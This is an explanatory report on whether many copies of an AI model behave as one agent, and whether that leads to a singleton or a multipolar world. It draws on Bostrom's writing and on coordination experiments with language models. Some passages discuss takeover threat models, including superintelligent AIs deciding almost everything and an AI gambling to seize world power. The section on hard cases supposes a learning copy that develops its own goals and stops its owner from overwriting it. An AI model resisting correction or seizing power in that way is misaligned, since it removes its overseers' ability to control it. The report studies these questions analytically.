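# Do unified multi-instance AI systems lead to a singleton or a multipolar world?

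## Two separate questions about future AI systems

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects a handful of companies to end up running most of the world's AI unless governments agree to prevent it. In a September 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described a scenario in which one to five companies own the giant data centres and each runs a million copies of each of its one to three smartest AIs. He said there would then be "basically 10 minds". If those minds were superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at almost every kind of thinking, they would "get to decide almost everything", from what armies of robots do to what people read on their phones.

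Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Writers on AI usually contrast it with a "multipolar" world, where several actors hold great power. Even ten powers can compete, form alliances and go to war with each other, which a sole ruler cannot do because no other powers remain. A separate question is whether the copies of a single AI, which could number in the millions, might act together as one system. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but such a system could still be one of several powerful actors.

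Kokotajlo counts a million copies as one mind and still estimates ten minds, so unity among copies can still leave more than one mind. The gap is small, though. His ranges multiply out to anywhere from one to fifteen minds, and later in the interview he speaks of "one to 10 minds". At the low end, all the copies would form one mind, and there would be no others.

### Models, instances and copies

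A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights until the program that uses them does well at tasks such as predicting text or writing code. Training takes an enormous amount of computing and leaves the developer with a file containing the weights.

To use the model, the developer loads the file onto chips and gives it an input. Each running copy is called an instance. Two people chatting with the same assistant at the same time are using two instances of one model. The instances have identical weights, but each works from its own conversation and notes, and in ordinary use neither can access the other's.

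Copying the file costs almost nothing, so the number of instances depends mostly on how many chips there are to run them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computers used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Li and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* how many agents (AIs that carry out long tasks by themselves) the whole industry could run. From projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits AI chip production, they calculate that the computing power produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Slow data centre construction could delay this. Li reports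 in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the ability to run agents grew much faster over that year than computing power, which grew 2.6 times.

An AI company can load the same model file a thousand times, whereas a firm cannot copy a brilliant engineer. The thousand instances start with the same skills and the same goals, if training gave the model any.

However, copies that start out the same don't necessarily act as one. Amodei's million copies can each work independently on unrelated tasks. It is also unclear how many minds they amount to. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about language models, compares several ways of counting. If each instance is a mind, a million copies are a million minds, most of them short-lived. If the mind is instead a persona, a stable character that the model sustains across its instances, then a model with only one persona would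 have only one mind. The main objection to the persona view is that instances have no psychological connection to one another. Two instances of the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time.

Kokotajlo counts AIs by model. If he counted by instance, the world he describes would have roughly ten million AI minds. The larger number probably isn't a serious problem for his remark, because he is worried about whose values decide things. That worry only requires the copies to share values, even if they disagree about many facts.

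### Brain emulation

Thought experiments about copied minds are older than language models, and many concern people. A brain emulation would be software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave like that person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them by the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

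Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it has none.

An emulation would be software, as easy to copy as an AI model, but each copy would begin with the same person's memories, loyalties and ambitions and then have its own experiences. A thousand copies of one person might work together better than a thousand strangers, but they might also disagree over who gets what. It is hard to say in advance whether such a group would be one actor or a thousand, so it is a good test case for any definition meant to distinguish the two.

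Nobody has emulated a human or is close to doing so. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on this goal. No method can yet record every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain. Mapping brain structure has progressed faster. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 in the first map, which was of a tiny worm, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, partly because AI now does much of the tracing.

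Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, presents the largest brain map to date, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Videos that supposedly showed the fly's brain playing video games soon spread. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". He noted that the creator of one popular demonstration had tuned it heavily to a single track, and that it made little use of what the virtual fly saw. Human emulations therefore remain hypothetical, and any conclusions drawn from them rest on reasoning about how such copies would behave.

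### Inside a system, and among systems

One question is how integrated the instances of a given AI system are. The system is unified if their goals and actions are so closely integrated that they behave as one agent. The instances might instead be individuated minds, each with its own goals, memories and control over itself, though such minds can still cooperate, as colleagues do. There are many degrees in between, and an observer could in principle place a system on this scale by studying that system alone.

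A separate question is how power is spread among AI systems and the people and governments behind them. We cannot answer it by studying one system, because the answer depends on who else exists and how strong they are. If a company runs a million tightly coordinated copies of its model and a rival catches up, the world goes from one leading power to two, even though the first company's system has not changed.

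Different facts bear on each question. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. These figures are evidence about how power is distributed, but not about whether the instances running on those chips behave as one agent or many.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that a firm staffed by AI copies would "look from the outside like a unified intelligence", because anything one copy learned could pass to all the others intact. Even a firm this unified could still have competitors, some with the same structure, and a government that taxes it.

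Some definitions combine the two questions. A draft paper, *The polarity problem*, calls the future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it, and multipolar if several do, through cooperation or conflict. That works well if every superintelligence is a compact agent with power of its own. It is harder to apply to copies, because one must first decide whether a million instances are one superintelligence or a million. It also gives an odd result if ten superintelligences obey the same government, since the future would count as multipolar although a single authority was in charge.

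If each question gets only two answers, there are four combinations:

| | Singleton | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | Bostrom's friendly superintelligent machine, too powerful for anyone to thwart | Kokotajlo's few companies, each running one AI in a million copies |
| **Individuated** | Bostrom's democratic world republic, with one government over many independent people | Today's great powers, each made up of millions of separate people |

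Bostrom meant the concept of a singleton to cover both a world republic and an all-powerful machine. A singleton "need not be monolithic", he wrote, and could contain a huge variety of independent agents who pursue their own aims, as citizens do in a liberal democracy. It is still a singleton if a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level.

The last combination also has an AI version. Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours a "distributed takeoff", in which millions or billions of small clusters of chips, some held by individuals, share in AI progress. He thinks this would require early coordination and regulation, because huge training runs and data centres bring huge returns to scale. It is a little unclear how to classify such a world, because one could say it has no poles if nobody in it holds a great share of power.

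Sorting outcomes into two columns also leaves out some cases. A world could have a single leading power but no singleton if one state or company were far stronger than all the others and still unable to control them.

Kokotajlo's own proposals give another reason to keep the questions apart. He would like the whole population to vote on which values the leading AIs have, which would spread power widely without adding to the ten minds. Power could also become concentrated while the number of AI systems stayed the same. In July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued for comparable AI in several companies and several countries, then conceded that this might still amount to an oligarchy: "a dozen CEOs and three presidents that get together".

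### Two tempting inferences

People often reason from the inside of a system to the shape of the world, and they do it in both directions.

The first inference is that a unified AI system will become a singleton. The argument is that instances of one model share weights and therefore goals, so they can coordinate without the quarrels and secrets that slow down human organisations. A group that coordinates this well will outgrow and outmanoeuvre everyone else, and eventually rule.

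The claim that unified AI systems lead to a singleton can be read in two ways. If it means that a unified system is a singleton by definition, it is wrong, because a unified system can have an equally unified rival. The more interesting, causal reading says that internal unity tends, over time, to produce a lead that nobody can overcome. The example of ten unified systems controlled by rivals doesn't refute the causal reading, because an arrangement can be possible and still be short-lived or very unlikely. But the causal reading needs further premises. The system has to stay unified as it grows, and its rivals must lack the same advantage or have less of it. If every company can run a million loyal copies, the copies alone put nobody ahead.

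Kokotajlo has given a reason to expect that a few leading powers could be reduced to one. In the July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a few companies with armies of superintelligences might be able to destroy their competitors. If all of those companies were in one country, that country would have a strong motive to strike its rivals before they caught up. This argument depends little on unity, because the motive comes from a temporary lead and the fear of losing it, and a country could have both even if its army consisted of separate minds.

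The second inference is that many minds make a multipolar world. This isn't true by definition either, because every functioning state already puts millions of separate minds under one government. The causal version is that many separate minds are unlikely to end up under one world authority, because minds with their own goals disagree and form factions that hold each other in check, which keeps power spread out. That holds only if they fail to build common institutions at a global scale and no faction wins outright.

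The historical evidence for a singleton is mixed. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, partly because human societies had grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. Separate human minds built all of these, but the trend has so far left the world with nearly two hundred sovereign states.

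## What makes many AI instances one unified system

One inference starts from the judgement that an AI system's instances act as one, and the other from the judgement that they are separate minds. People often judge that instances act as one because they are all "the same AI", which can mean four things: they have the same weights; they have the same goals; they share a memory or communicate in some other way; or they have a common controller, someone who can instruct, change and stop all of them.

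The four usually occur together because one company trains a model, writes its instructions, connects the copies and runs them on its own chips. But each can exist without the other three.

### Weights, goals, communication and control

Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Of the 32 models that Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), 15 had public weights. Suppose a campaign for a new airport and the campaign against it both download the same model to write their leaflets. The two instances have identical weights, but they work towards opposite goals, never communicate and answer to different people.

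AI systems can share a goal without having anything else in common. For example, two charities that have never heard of each other could use AIs built by different companies to plan the eradication of malaria.

With copies, "the same goals" is also ambiguous. Copies that all want malaria gone want the same state of the world. Copies that each want as many points as possible for themselves have goals that match word for word, yet they are in conflict. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had AI models play a game that shows the difference exactly. In each round, every player gets 10 points and puts some number C, from 0 to 10, into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot's total T by 1.6 and split it evenly. With two players, each one earns

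(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

A point in the pot therefore returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it, and another 0.8 to the partner. A player who cares only about its own total should give nothing, and if both players do that, each ends the round with 10 points. Two players who cared about their combined total would give everything and end with 16 each. Two perfect copies can each miss out on those 6 extra points just because "my points" refers to a different player for each copy.

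AI systems can communicate without having the same aims or the same maker. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, notes that systems from different companies can work together seamlessly. AI agents representing the buyer and seller of a house, built on different models, could exchange thousands of messages while each tries to get the better deal for its client.

Shared control alone does not make AI instances one system. A bank might use one company's model to answer customers, another's to look for fraud and a third's to write code. The bank can switch off any of them, but they have different weights and tasks, are not linked, and have no information about one another.

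A system counts as unified if its instances behave as one agent, whether or not they have the same weights. Identical weights make similar goals and habits likely, while communication and control help instances coordinate their actions. Even instances with exactly the same goals need some way to coordinate, because they have to settle who does what, and each may have information that the others need. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that shared values do not guarantee coordination among copies of emulated people.

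### Why sharing a goal and a channel may not be enough

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give a small mathematical example of how this can go wrong. Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners who want the same thing, and they take turns to send messages. They have to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. There are three hidden clues, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is

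1/2 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose each message names only the action the speaker currently favours. Alice goes first. She doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her, and she names action 1 if b₁ is +1 and action 0 otherwise. Bob can now work out b₁, and his own estimate becomes 1/2 + b₁(0.20 + 0.15·b₂). The bracket is positive whatever his clue is, so he always repeats Alice's choice, and she learns nothing about b₂. They agree immediately and keep agreeing, but in a quarter of cases (when b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1) the three clues together favour the other action.

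The problem disappears if they send probabilities. Say b₁ is +1. Alice reports 70%, and Bob replies with 85% or 55%, depending on his clue. If Alice hears 55% and holds b₃ = +1, she works out that the correct probability is 45% and changes her mind.

Alice and Bob reason by the same rules, so they are about as alike as two minds can be, but they still fail to act as one when their messages carry too little information. Real language models can also fail because the probabilities they share are unreliable. When Shi and colleagues had pairs of models solve a puzzle, the models often did no better when they stated probabilities than when they only named moves, for this reason. Performance improved consistently once the researchers corrected the probabilities, so that options a model rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time.

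Identical weights might do more to unify AI instances in future. Two instances of one model represent information in the same way internally, so in principle they could exchange those representations directly. Instances that can only send text benefit much less from identical weights.

### Do copies work better with each other than with other models?

If identical weights were enough to make one agent, a model should do about as well with its copy as it does alone. The experiment by Davidson and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They generated mazes on a six-by-six grid and gave each of two instances a map with a different half of the squares hidden. The instances could write to each other freely, but they had to agree on every move and had at most 50 turns. For comparison, a single instance worked alone with both half-maps. Each model played 100 games with its own copy.

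Nearly all the models did reliably worse with their copy than alone, although the two copies together had exactly the same information as a single copy. The transcripts help to explain why. In one game, two instances of Grok 3 used different coordinate conventions despite having identical weights. The first gave positions as row then column, and the second read them as column then row. Neither noticed at the start, because the maze began at (1,1) and ended at (5,5), which read the same either way. Pairs did better when they spelled out their conventions at the beginning, and a single opening message from a strong model, OpenAI's o3, substantially improved the results of two weaker models.

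Some results do favour copies. Two models labelled disagreements in conversations from 53 pairings, and the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when the partners were identical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. But Claude Sonnet 4 did better with two rival models than with its own copy, though the difference was within statistical uncertainty. Its copies sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm the previous move. At other times they split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't interpret, so the test probably understates how well they did.

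Scores also depended on the partner's ability and on which model spoke first. GPT-4.1 mini and o3 together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when o3 spoke second, on a scale where 1 is a complete solution.

Copies could have a clearer advantage when they cannot communicate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to pick one option from a list, with a reward if an unseen partner picked the same one. The score was the chance that two random players matched, multiplied by the number of options, so blind guessing scores about 1. On one set of questions, human volunteers scored 1.85, a group of three Llama models from Meta scored 2.24, and a pair of Qwen models from Alibaba scored 1.92. Models in single-family groups matched each other substantially better than models in mixed-family groups.

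However, Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 have different weights, so models in the same family aren't necessarily copies. The models also often relied on weak cues. When asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option listed. Two copies with that habit will make the same choice if they see the same list, but not if their lists start with different options.

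Other experiments found that being a copy mattered little. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 in teams of its own copies, o4-mini scored 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Older game-playing agents, which learned by trial and error, usually did much worse with unfamiliar partners. The Hanabi result covers one pair of models, and the paper describes it as preliminary. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of pairs of different models in four simple games, with ten repetitions of each set-up. Models with at least 32 billion weights cooperated with one another just as they did with their own copies. When one of them played a model with 8 billion weights, which tended to defect, both ended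 up defecting.

A model's behaviour can also depend on who it believes its partner is. Long and Teplica had four instances of one model play their pot game together, telling some groups that the other players were the same model and other groups only that they were AI agents. When told to prioritise the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if it thought it was playing itself. When told to maximise its own points, Meta's Llama 4 contributed significantly less if it thought it was playing itself. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. In their earlier two-player games, where the partner was secretly a different model, Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen3 tended to give less to a supposed copy when told to serve the common good, and more when told to be selfish.

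These results are thin evidence of what a million copies would do. The groups had two to five members, nearly all the tasks were games, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The maze results also suggest that the difficulty may shrink as models improve, since GPT-5, one of the strongest models tested, lost almost no performance when it worked with its copy, even on larger grids. But Shi and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that current agents still don't reliably combine what each of them knows.

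### Types, tokens and levels of individuality

Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter "a". For AI, one can treat a policy as the type. A policy is a rule that maps everything a system has experienced so far to what it does next. While a model's weights stay fixed, all its instances follow the same policy, and each conversation is a token of it. Retraining gradually changes the policy, and with enough training the model becomes a different type.

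The two Grok instances in the maze were tokens of one type, but they saw different maps, so their histories differed enough for them to misunderstand each other. Kokotajlo's ten minds are ten types, and we can learn little about whether the tokens act together by counting types. The two airport campaigns also use a single type, because they share a policy and differ only in their instructions.

What gets copied also matters. *How to Count AIs* points out that a developer can copy only the weights, the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions), or both of these plus the agent's entire conversation so far. Copying everything is much more like splitting one agent in two, because both copies remember starting the task and it is unclear which is the original.

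One recent scheme locates individuality at three levels. The top level is the autonomous agent, which chooses its own goals, owns resources and keeps itself in existence. An agent can contain many policies, each pursuing its own task over time with a budget and some freedom. The lowest level consists of capabilities, which are skills the system can store and load when it needs them. A system can therefore be one agent at the top even if its policies and capabilities are very diverse. Similarly, the nerve cells and liver cells in a human body are highly specialised and very different, but none can live or reproduce for long without the rest of the body.

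Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the idea of a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong, and that AI will be plural and social. Part of their case is that when individual models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason through a hard problem, they produce something like a debate between several perspectives, and encouraging this makes their answers more accurate. Agents can also copy themselves, give each copy a subtask and then recombine the results.

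These examples show that one set of weights can produce more than one viewpoint. But the internal debate ends in a single answer to a single user, and the copies hand their results back, so there is still one agent at the top level. Evans and colleagues have a stronger case for agents with separate controllers, such as a government's AI that audits a company's AI.

### Could the larger system rewrite the part?

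One test of whether a part of a system is an individual is whether the larger system could rewrite it at will. If it could, the part isn't sovereign, even if the larger system never interferes. Humans are largely sovereign in this sense. A state can imprison its citizens, but it cannot edit their memories, and indoctrination is slow and unreliable. Today's AI instances have very little sovereignty, because whoever runs them can change their instructions and notes, and whoever holds the weights can retrain them.

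The test is useful because it applies however different the parts look. Specialists with their own skills and experiences would still be parts of one system if a central authority could replace their goals at any time. For today's models, that authority is usually a company's staff, so the system that passes the test includes people as well as AIs.

Sovereignty also involves control, and control and shared goals can each exist without the other. A probe sent to a distant star could be impossible to correct and still pursue exactly its original aims. Conversely, Claude Sonnet 4's copies had no power to resist their operators, but they still got stuck in the maze.

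"At will" overstates how precisely developers can control a model. Nobody understands in much detail what a model's billions of weights mean, as *How to Count AIs* stresses, so people mostly have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. A developer can delete an instance or retrain the model, but it cannot reliably find one unwanted goal and remove only that.

### Hard cases

Some systems have a few of the four features and lack the others, or lose them over time:

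| Case | Same weights | Same goals | Communication | Common control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, two hostile owners | Yes | No | No | No |
| One owner, many models | No | If the owner assigns them | If the owner connects them | Yes, perhaps shared with suppliers |
| A copy that learns and drifts | Only at first | Perhaps only at first | Possibly | While the owner can overwrite it |
| A swarm that loses its shared memory | Yes, until instances retrain | At first | No | Weak or none |

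If two hostile armies run the same downloaded model, there are two systems, because each army can rewrite only its own copies and the copies work towards opposite ends. Whether the armies count as one pole or two is a separate question that depends on which units one counts. Because the copies share weights, each side can study its opponent's AI by experimenting on its own, and both AIs will tend to have the same blind spots. The copies could conceivably use their similarity to cooperate against both owners, but none of the experiments above tested anything like that.

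A single owner can make many different models into a unified system if it gives them compatible goals and connects them well. The Hanabi teams and the cooperation among larger models suggest that different weights aren't a serious obstacle. An owner who rents the models writes their instructions, but the suppliers hold the weights and could change them or cut off access.

A copy that keeps learning is harder to classify. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical agent that begins as one version of Claude and over time receives new weights, instructions and experiences. No single change necessarily makes it a different agent. If its owner regularly merges what it has learned back into the other copies, it resembles a specialist gaining experience. If it develops its own goals and can stop its owner from overwriting it, it has effectively left the system. The owner would consider this misalignment.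 It resembles cancer, in which cells escape the body's control over their growth.

Suppose ten thousand instances record everything they learn in a shared memory, and then the connection fails. At that moment they still have the same weights, goals and record of the past, so they can carry on with plans they have already made. But each one then learns things the others don't know, and their plans go out of date. Little has changed if the connection returns after an hour, but if every instance keeps learning for ten years before it returns, there may be ten thousand separate minds.

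Unity is a matter of degree, so there is no particular day in those ten years on which one system becomes many. It can also depend on the task, since the swarm may stay well coordinated on problems it planned for but not on new ones. The maze experiment suggests a rough way to measure unity, by comparing a group's performance with that of a single agent that has all the group's information. The smaller the difference, the more the group behaves like one agent on that task.

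The copies in a maze win or lose together, so a good score would be weak evidence of how they would behave if some stood to lose by cooperating, for example if half had to shut down to free chips for the rest. Long and Teplica's game is a very mild version of that conflict. Four copies of Llama 4, with instructions that favoured neither the group nor the individual, ended up contributing almost nothing, even when told that they were playing against themselves.

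## What a singleton is

The definition of a singleton that most writers now cite comes from Bostrom's 2005 note, which calls it a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom used it for years before he settled on this definition. In September 1998, *Re: List of Zone Barriers* (Bostrom, 1998), a message to an online mailing list, described a singleton as a power with no external competition, limited only by physical nature and by standards it sets for itself. Two months later, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (Bostrom, 1998), he wrote that he was still looking for "a really good definition".

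Bostrom says such an agency would have two powers. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It could also effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An empire that defeated every invader but could not collect taxes in half its provinces would have only the first power. The United Nations has neither, since it can't stop a powerful state from defying it and depends on its members for money.

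Whether something is a singleton also depends on who else is around. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach, so it would stop being one if its Mars colony broke away, even if nothing on Earth had changed. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. The cutoff is a little vague, because a civilisation a thousand light years away might be close enough to see but too far away to attack, and Bostrom doesn't say whether it would count.

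### From a world republic to a moral code

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, an all-powerful machine, and a "transcending upload" (an emulated person who has become superintelligent and come to dominate the world). *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) adds a stable alliance of leading powers, so the single agency at the top can have several members.

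A singleton could also exist without a government. All sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense, and therefore as a singleton.

The other example is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to favor one another, for instance by trading only among themselves. An outsider loses little by ignoring the code while it has few followers, but loses much more once followers are numerous and can tell who complies. Even people who dislike the code then have a selfish reason to adopt it. If everyone does, and the code is prescriptive enough to steer the whole of society towards common goals, the result is a singleton on Bostrom's account.

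All of these examples could solve global coordination problems. An arms race is a typical case: every country might be better off if all of them stopped, but each fears being the only one to stop. Bostrom thought it useful to have one term for everything that would let a civilisation solve such problems, so his concept is much broader than world government.

### One authority, many agents

The idea that a singleton need not be monolithic goes back to Bostrom's 1998 mailing-list messages. In September, he wrote that a singleton could choose to contain "a tooth-and-claw ecology", so the minds inside it need not get along. In November, he added that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind". The 2005 definition restricts this a little, because a singleton must be able to prevent internal threats, so its inhabitants can compete for anything except supremacy.

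The authority might also be hard to notice. Another member of the mailing list, Peter McCluskey, thought Bostrom was describing a "noncoercive world government", and that the words sounded odd together. Bostrom replied that a singleton could make it physically impossible for uploads to injure or rob each other, or to forcibly stop others from joining communities of their choice. It wouldn't have to give anyone orders. The 2005 note describes a similar machine that quietly guarantees security and might even increase the diversity of its population if that served its goals.

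At the other extreme, a singleton might have no inhabitants. *Singleton*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, points out that a singleton could destroy civilisation as soon as it came to power.

Even if we knew that a singleton would rule the world in 2100, we wouldn't know how many minds it would contain or whether its AI instances would behave as one agent. A million copies with identical goals could be a singleton, and so could a parliament of AIs that disagree but accept the results of its votes. Bostrom wrote in 2004 that a singleton is monolithic only "in the trivial sense" that it has some mechanism or decision procedure for solving its internal coordination problems. The members of the parliament can disagree about any issue, as long as a vote settles it and the losers can't overturn the result.

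### Shared values with nobody in command

Cultures that converge on the same values don't obviously gain a way to make decisions together. In an example by Shi and colleagues, the ideal reasoners Alice and Bob want the same thing but can still settle on the wrong action. If every state came to believe that its own people should rule the world, the states would be in conflict for the same reason as copies that each want the most points for themselves. To form a singleton, the converging cultures would need to want the same outcome for the world and have some way to plan together.

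Even if they had both, none of them could necessarily make anyone else do anything. It is unclear whether such a world has a decision-making agency at all, and the answer depends on which of two readings of "singleton" is used.

In the strict sense, a singleton exists only if some agency can enforce its decisions on everyone within its reach, including those who no longer agree with it. The agency could be a person, a machine, a parliament or an organised alliance. In the loose sense, a singleton exists whenever the world behaves in a coordinated way, for whatever reason.

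Bostrom's writings give some support both to the reading that a singleton must be able to enforce coordination and to the reading that coordination is enough. Preventing threats and controlling a domain both suggest enforcement, and his 2004 essay counts a moral code as a singleton only if it includes provisions for its own stability and enforcement. But his 2005 note includes converging cultures without mentioning such provisions. Other definitions differ in the same way. LessWrong's requires the ability to prevent threats to the agency's supremacy, while the one on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". *Superintelligence 8*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents, which could fit either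 reading.

Suppose five states each have their own army and their own unified AI system. Over several decades, all five AIs come to share the goal of minimizing suffering worldwide. They share their research, divide up the work and never threaten each other. This world is a singleton on the loose reading but multipolar on the strict one, because nobody could overrule a state that stopped cooperating.

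Now suppose one of the five states retrains its AI, which then seeks as much territory as possible. The other four can plead, boycott it or fight, but they might lose. On the strict reading, there were always five powers, and one has turned hostile. On the loose reading, there was a singleton, and one training run ended it without any government falling or army moving.

The loose reading also allows a world to be both a singleton and multipolar, though the two are usually contrasted. In the same reading group, *Superintelligence 17* summarises a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. The five-state example would be both, because nobody took over. From here on, this report therefore uses "singleton" in the strict sense. The loose sense is still useful for asking whether a civilisation can avoid arms races, but we may learn little from the answer about who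 holds power.

The two readings can also disagree in the opposite direction. In 1998 Bostrom associated singletons with global efficiency and said that a wasteful race to colonise space, which Hanson had modelled, would be incompatible with the singleton hypothesis. But a government able to stop such a race might choose not to. In line with the strict reading, a commenter in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another reading group discussion, argued that a singleton is whatever attains and keeps ultimate power in society, however little it uses that power.

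| World | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| A republic with the only army, whose provinces work together | Singleton | Singleton |
| Five armed states whose AIs happen to want the same thing | Not a singleton | Singleton |
| A government that could stop its provinces from ruining the oceans, but doesn't | Singleton | Not a singleton |
| A moral code whose followers can defeat anyone who breaks away | Singleton, if the code also governs matters such as tax and territory | Singleton |

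Space colonies are harder to classify, because a central authority might need centuries to reach one that rebelled. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could send out only colonisers with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including one requiring them to give their descendants the same desire. That law would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The colonists would obey because of their values, as in the five-state world, but an authority would have enforced its laws in advance by installing those values and setting up the checks that preserve them. This satisfies the strict reading only while the checks work, since a colony that defected could become an independent power.

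### The singleton hypothesis

In his 1998 "singleton thesis", Bostrom claimed that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". In a 2005 note, he made the weaker claim that a singleton will form eventually, which he called the singleton hypothesis and thought more likely true than not.

Bostrom sees the historical trend towards larger political units continuing in multinational organisations and regional alliances. He also argues that new technologies, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI, could make a singleton easier to create and maintain. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with atomic precision, could also prevent others from catching up. People might want a singleton if coordination problems became more pressing, especially after a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the League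 of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

He also names forces that could work against a singleton. As more of life moves online, wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. If the costs and risks of a singleton outweighed its benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

The historical trend is weaker support than the technological argument. Smaller societies often merged because they faced a common enemy, and a union of the whole world would have no outsiders to unite against. The two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but neither was a singleton, because members kept control of their own armies.

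The word "eventually" matters, though. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might last forever, because surveillance and other security technologies could stop internal challenges from emerging. If so, a world of separate powers would last only if a singleton never formed. If the chance of one forming were 1% per century, the probability that one had formed after 100 centuries would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The argument fails if the chance shrinks over time, for example because independent colonies spread too far for anyone to control them all.

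Bostrom's estimate also covers his broad concept of a singleton, which includes the converging cultures. A singleton in the strict sense can't be more likely than one in the broad sense, and may be much less likely.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The decisive lead that Bostrom mentioned in 2005 later became known as a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence* defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more specifically as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents.

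A decisive strategic advantage is relative to its time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction. A country that could destroy all its rivals, but would be destroyed in the process, would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

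An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without creating a singleton. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, which analyzes how AI might provide one, compares it to the advantage the United States had early in the Cold War, when it had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them and the Soviet Union did not. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war. President Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

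The American advantage may not have been decisive. When a member of Grace's reading group suggested that it might have been, another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* makes "plausible political will" part of the definition. Its example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity, which a terrorist group might use but a democracy would not. This definition is sensible for predicting who will attack, but Bostrom's is better for describing the distribution of power, because rivals have to take an advantage into account even if its holder is currently reluctant to use it.

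*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) recounts Bostrom's argument that the factors that dissuade human organisations from seizing power would restrain an AI less. A government with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline the gamble, but an AI with no aversion to risk might take it. The paper objects that a superintelligent power may never gain a large enough advantage to face that choice.

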